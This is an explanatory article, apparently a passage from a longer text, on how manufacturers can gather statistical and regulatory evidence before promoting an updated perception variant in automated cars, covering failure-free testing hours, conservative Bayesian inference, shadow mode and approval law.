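Component analysis uses earlier behaviour to identify the component that is probably faulty. In the example, the updated variant is right in three out of four disagreements (0.6 of 0.8 percentage points), so a supervisor that always chose it would be wrong in the remaining quarter. A record for specific conditions can be a better guide. If reviewers have found that a camera-based variant was wrong in 45 of 50 disagreements in heavy spray, there is good reason to doubt it in those conditions. For an unusual scene such as an overturned lorry, there may be no record.

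Even a strong record for one variant may not justify ignoring a warning from the other. Suppose one variant reports a lorry ahead, the other doesn't, and past disagreements suggest a 10% chance that the warning is right. A 10% chance of hitting a lorry at motorway speed is unacceptable. Component analysis is therefore probably more useful for finding a sensor that needs repair, or for deciding whether to promote the updated variant, than for overruling a warning.

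A micro-experiment is an action that the system plans in order to reduce its uncertainty. For example, the car could release the accelerator and move slightly to one side of its lane to view a dark shape from another angle. Suppose the shape is equally likely to be a lorry or a shadow. If the system reports a lorry from a new view in 90% of cases when one is there and in 10% when it is a shadow, one positive report raises the probability of a lorry from 50% to 90%. A second, independent report raises it to about 99%. The car changes its angle instead of waiting because successive images from the same position would not be independent.

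The car may have little time for this experiment. Hard braking from 30 metres per second takes about 56 metres. If the disagreement begins 150 metres before the possible obstacle, the car has about three seconds to investigate before it must brake, and at 80 metres it has 0.8 seconds. The experiment must also be safe whichever variant is right, so the supervisor has to check it like any other action and, for example, rule out moving sideways when a motorcycle is alongside.

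The 2020 proposal presents the whole scheme as a vision and gives a first formal description of its components and how they work together. The later lane-change tests did not include component analysis or micro-experiments, so they did not measure how often either would identify the faulty variant.

### How many hours without a failure?

"Long enough" depends on the failure rate that the manufacturer wants to rule out. If dangerous failures happen independently at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the probability of seeing none in $n$ hours is $e^{-\lambda n}$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence:

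$$\lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Showing that failures happen less than once in 10 million hours therefore takes about 30 million hours without one. A fleet of 10,000 cars driving eight hours a day would need 375 days. A single failure would lengthen the trial considerably:

| Failures during the trial | Hours needed | Days for 10,000 cars |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 million | 375 |
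| 1 | 47 million | 593 |
| 2 | 63 million | 787 |

Car makers usually release software every six months once a model is in production, according to *Lifecycle Management of Automotive Safety-Critical Over the Air Updates* (Guissouma, Hohl and colleagues, 2022). At that pace, the next update would arrive halfway through the trial. The manufacturer could use about 20,500 cars instead of 10,000, skip some updates or accept a weaker claim. Six months of data from 10,000 cars could show only that failures happen less than once in about 5 million hours.

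The calculation also assumes that the software and the driving conditions stay the same and that somebody notices every failure.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that the 95% means software with a higher failure rate would have had at most a 5% chance of producing such a clean record, not that the software has a 95% chance of being safe enough. They also advise against extrapolating a falling trend in human take-overs to support a safety claim. The same objection applies to a falling number of disagreements.

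### What the old version's record can add

The $3/n$ rule does not use what the manufacturer knew before the trial. Bayesian inference includes this knowledge as a prior estimate, but when a trial produces no failures, the result depends heavily on that estimate. Conservative Bayesian inference reduces the risk of assuming too much. The assessor states only a limited belief, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below a target, and the method uses the least favourable prior estimate compatible with that belief.

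Let $\varepsilon$ be the target rate, $\theta$ the assessor's confidence that the software meets it, and $p$ the less demanding rate that the trial is meant to establish. The least favourable case puts all the confidence $\theta$ on a rate of exactly $\varepsilon$. It puts the remaining doubt on a rate just above $p$, because unsafe software is hardest to detect when it only just misses the requirement. After $n$ miles without a failure, the confidence that the rate is at most $p$ is

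$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-p)^n}.$$

Zhao and colleagues applied this to road deaths. American drivers had 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. Under the $3/n$ rule, showing that an autonomous car is at least as safe takes 275 million miles without a death. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs only 69 million, while one who is 10% confident needs 476 million.

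The saving comes from a very strong prior belief. An assessor who is 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than people must be at least 90% confident that it is as safe as people, so the 69 million miles only raise that confidence from 90% to 95%. It is hard to see what could support such a belief for learned perception. Zhao and colleagues suggest that support could come from a simple, separately verified safety system that backs up the learned software.

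In the published scenario for a software update, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, and the assessor has some confidence that the new version is no worse. The table shows how many more miles the new version must drive without a death to support the same claim at 95% confidence. The last column gives the published results, and the middle column applies the same formula to an old version with no record.

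| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Miles needed with no record for the old version | Miles needed after 69 million miles with the old version |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69 million | 0 |
| 99% | 79 million | About 19 million |
| 80% | 194 million | About 170 million |

At 99% confidence, the old record replaces about three-quarters of the new testing. At 80%, it replaces only around an eighth, and the new version needs more than twice as many miles as the old one did.

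With 80% confidence, an even longer clean record for the old version can eventually increase the amount of testing the new one needs. The assessor has to allow for the possibility that the old version is almost perfect and the new one just misses the requirement. A very long clean record gives this possibility more weight because it makes the old version more likely to be almost perfect.

*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) covers the same problem for systems that act only on demand, such as a nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown system. In one example, the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000, and 90% sure that the new system is no worse. Before any testing, the cautious estimate is that the new system fails on 11% of demands. After 1,000 tests without a failure, this falls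 to 0.104%. After 10,000 it is 0.1%, and further tests hardly change it.

The estimate stops there because the assessor has given no reason to believe that the old system is better than one failure in 1,000, or that the new system is better than the old one. To get past this limit, the assessor needs stronger evidence about the old system, such as evidence supporting some probability that it has no faults. Claiming such a probability may be reasonable for a small shutdown program, but not for a perception network with known errors.

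Littlewood and colleagues also warn against reusing the estimate for the old system as the starting point for the new one, even when the assessor is certain that the new system is at least as good. Although this seems cautious, it gives too optimistic a result after failure-free tests, because the assessor does not know whether the new system is any better in the cases where the old one was already very reliable.

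Littlewood and colleagues use invented numbers in their examples, and they know of no case in which an assessor has put a figure on the belief that a new system is no worse than the old one. Running both variants on the same inputs could help assessors estimate that figure. Suppose reviewers examine 20 unrelated disagreements and find that the updated variant was right in 18. If the variants were equally good, the update would do at least this well in about one of every 5,000 such reviews. Littlewood and colleagues mention side-by-side running as a reason to keep revising such beliefs, but they leave the method for future work.

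Twenty disagreements between the variants can show which is right more often, but not which causes fewer deaths. The updated variant may detect traffic cones better but motorcycles worse, so reviewers should give more weight to dangerous mistakes.

A similar calculation applies when the software stays the same but the driving conditions change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a car that has driven in a city in autumn and winter and will now drive there in spring and summer. If the assessor is 90% confident that the new season is no more dangerous, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones, and the benefit levels off as the winter record grows. Reusing summer evidence for winter would be harder to justify, since few assessors would be 90% confident that winter is no more dangerous than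 summer. A manufacturer that tests an update in summer should therefore repeat much of the trial before relying on the update in winter.

### What shadow mode cannot show

A trial of 30 million hours would be hard to justify if the updated variant controlled the cars throughout. Shadow mode avoids that risk because the updated variant has no influence on the cars.

The disadvantage of shadow mode is that the updated variant is never tested in the situations its own decisions would lead to. Suppose it steers 5 centimetres too far to the left at every decision. In shadow mode, the certified variant keeps the car in the middle of the lane, so each of the updated variant's suggestions is off by only 5 centimetres. If the updated variant were driving and did not correct itself, the car would be a metre off course after 20 decisions, or two seconds.

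Other drivers also respond to what the car does. If the updated variant would have moved into a gap but the certified variant stays in lane, nobody finds out whether the driver behind would have braked. If the certified variant brakes where the updated variant would have driven on, a safe outcome does not show that braking was necessary, as Salako and Muhammad point out for safety monitors. Someone has to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise, usually in a simulation, and the answer depends on how the simulation models the other drivers.

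Shadow mode tests perception better than it tests driving decisions. If the updated variant reports a lorry 60 metres ahead, the lorry's position does not depend on which variant is in charge. The car will usually get closer, and later measurements can show whether the report was right. Where possible, a different sensor or a human reviewer should check the report, because the same network may make the same mistake at close range.

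A large American field trial of warning systems for connected cars shows what such a review requires. According to Salako and Muhammad, the cars recorded sensor data and communication with other vehicles ten times a second, along with synchronised video. Analysts later reviewed the recordings and noted the road layout, lighting, weather and manoeuvre. Events were classified as valid alerts, false alerts, missed alerts or cases in which the system rightly stayed silent. For a perception update, the log would also need to include the software version and the output of both variants.

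In the published lane-change scheme, the supervisor tries the updated variant's suggestions first. Unlike in shadow mode, that variant often controls the car, so its trial includes the consequences of its own decisions. But the certified variant's veto can hide some of the updated variant's dangerous mistakes. If the updated variant suggests moving into an occupied lane and the certified variant blocks the move, the trip ends without an accident. An assessor who counts only accidents will count that trip in the updated variant's favor, even though promotion would remove the veto that kept the trip safe. Assessors should therefore review each blocked suggestion and count it as a failure if the action would have been dangerous.

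A manufacturer could combine both kinds of trial. The updated variant would first run in shadow mode, then control a few cars under the veto, and then more cars as the evidence grew. Salako and Muhammad describe confidence bootstrapping, an earlier method by Bishop and colleagues that uses conservative Bayesian inference to decide how far each stage may go.

After 3 million hours without a dangerous mistake, the $3/n$ rule puts the upper limit on the failure rate at roughly one per million hours. If the updated variant then controlled cars for 100,000 hours, the probability of at least one dangerous failure would be just under 10% at that limit. This assumes that shadow-mode results still apply once the variant is driving, so the first stage on the road should be much shorter than that.

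### Shadow mode in the car industry

AutoDevSafeOps, a German research project that ended in September 2025, worked on ways to update safety-critical car software continuously. Its partners included the supplier Bosch and several universities, according to Fraunhofer IKS's *AutoDevSafeOps*. The project divided the life of an update into seven phases, from planning to monitoring in service. Its final report, *MANNHEIM* (Klöss, Bohara and colleagues, 2025), lists more than 80 methods and tools, including some for simulating and validating updates in shadow mode.

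The project's publications include a 2023 paper by Guissouma, Zink and Sax on continuously assessing the safety of updated learned models in shadow mode. A student thesis from the same year compares software platforms for running such tests in a car.

Klöss and colleagues conclude that safe, continuous software development for vehicles is possible and that the project's approach shortens the time needed to deliver an update safely. Their summary bases this on four industrial use cases: monitoring with field data, virtual testing, wireless updates for cooperating vehicles, and documentation along the supply chain. It gives no figures for the time saved or for failures in service. These demonstrations are useful, but they do not show how much shadow driving would justify removing a certified variant's veto. Fraunhofer IKS concludes that updatable, safety-critical AI systems need ongoing monitoring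 and fallback mechanisms.

Guissouma and colleagues had earlier tried to reduce the evidence each update needs. In their approach, every software component has a contract that states what it assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees in return. If a new version needs no additional assumptions and keeps all the old guarantees, the components that depend on it should still work. They tried this on a laboratory model of a car's electronics with three updates to an adaptive cruise control. Engineers can often verify the guarantees of a conventional program, but a perception component might guarantee that it "reports every vehicle within 80 metres", and checking that brings back the problem of the 30 million hours.

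### What the law allows

If the law requires a new approval, the updated variant cannot take over until that approval is granted, even if its service data are clean. Many countries, including those of the European Union, use type approval, in which an authority approves a vehicle model before the manufacturer can sell it. UN Regulation 156 covers software updates to such vehicles. According to Guissouma and colleagues, it requires a new type approval whenever an update affects a safety criterion of the vehicle or one of its subsystems. A new version of the perception software for automated lane changes would almost certainly affect such a criterion. The manufacturer can submit shadow-mode results as evidence, but the authority still makes the decision.

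*Rethinking Certification for Higher Trust and Ethical Safeguarding of Autonomous Systems* reviewed vehicle standards from 2016 to 2022 and found only seven that provide for updating a certified system without repeating the whole certification. *Transfer Assurance* explains that current practice would require a full new assessment and a new safety case for a retrained model. It argues that the work should instead be proportional to the change, although the size of a change is hard to judge for a retrained network.

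The United States has no type approval for cars. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the regulator can require a recall if a defect appears later. A manufacturer could therefore promote a variant on service evidence alone, but this would not give the variant official approval.

American law on medical devices comes closer to what the update scheme needs. Under section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. In its guidance for devices with AI, the FDA expects the plan to describe the intended changes, how they will be developed and tested, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the plan is approved, the manufacturer can make changes that follow it without submitting a new application. The agreed tests can include service data,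 but a good service record does not authorise a change that the plan leaves out.

The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk AI systems. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, which is the Act's check that a system meets its requirements. Changes to a system that continues to learn in service do not count as substantial modifications if the provider specified them in advance and included them in the first assessment. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Act leaves cars largely to the separate law on vehicle approval, so this rule would not directly cover the lane-change assistant.

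Under the rules for vehicle updates, medical devices and high-risk AI, no new version gains approved status on service evidence alone. A similar arrangement for cars would need an authority to accept the promotion test before the trial begins. The plan could specify the number of hours, the weather and roads to include, which disagreements are dangerous enough to end the trial, and who reviews the others. Fixing these conditions in advance would also stop a manufacturer from ending the trial as soon as the results looked good.

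Software could handle some of the paperwork. *Using Signed Formulas for Online Certification* (Wenzel, Berg and Fetzer, 2024) proposes a partly automated process in which the participants supply digitally signed evidence and a reasoning program checks it against the requirements. People can supply evidence that a program cannot produce. For a promotion, such a system could confirm that an authorised laboratory had signed a report of 30 million hours without a dangerous mistake, but it could not check whether both variants had driven past an overturned lorry without reporting it.
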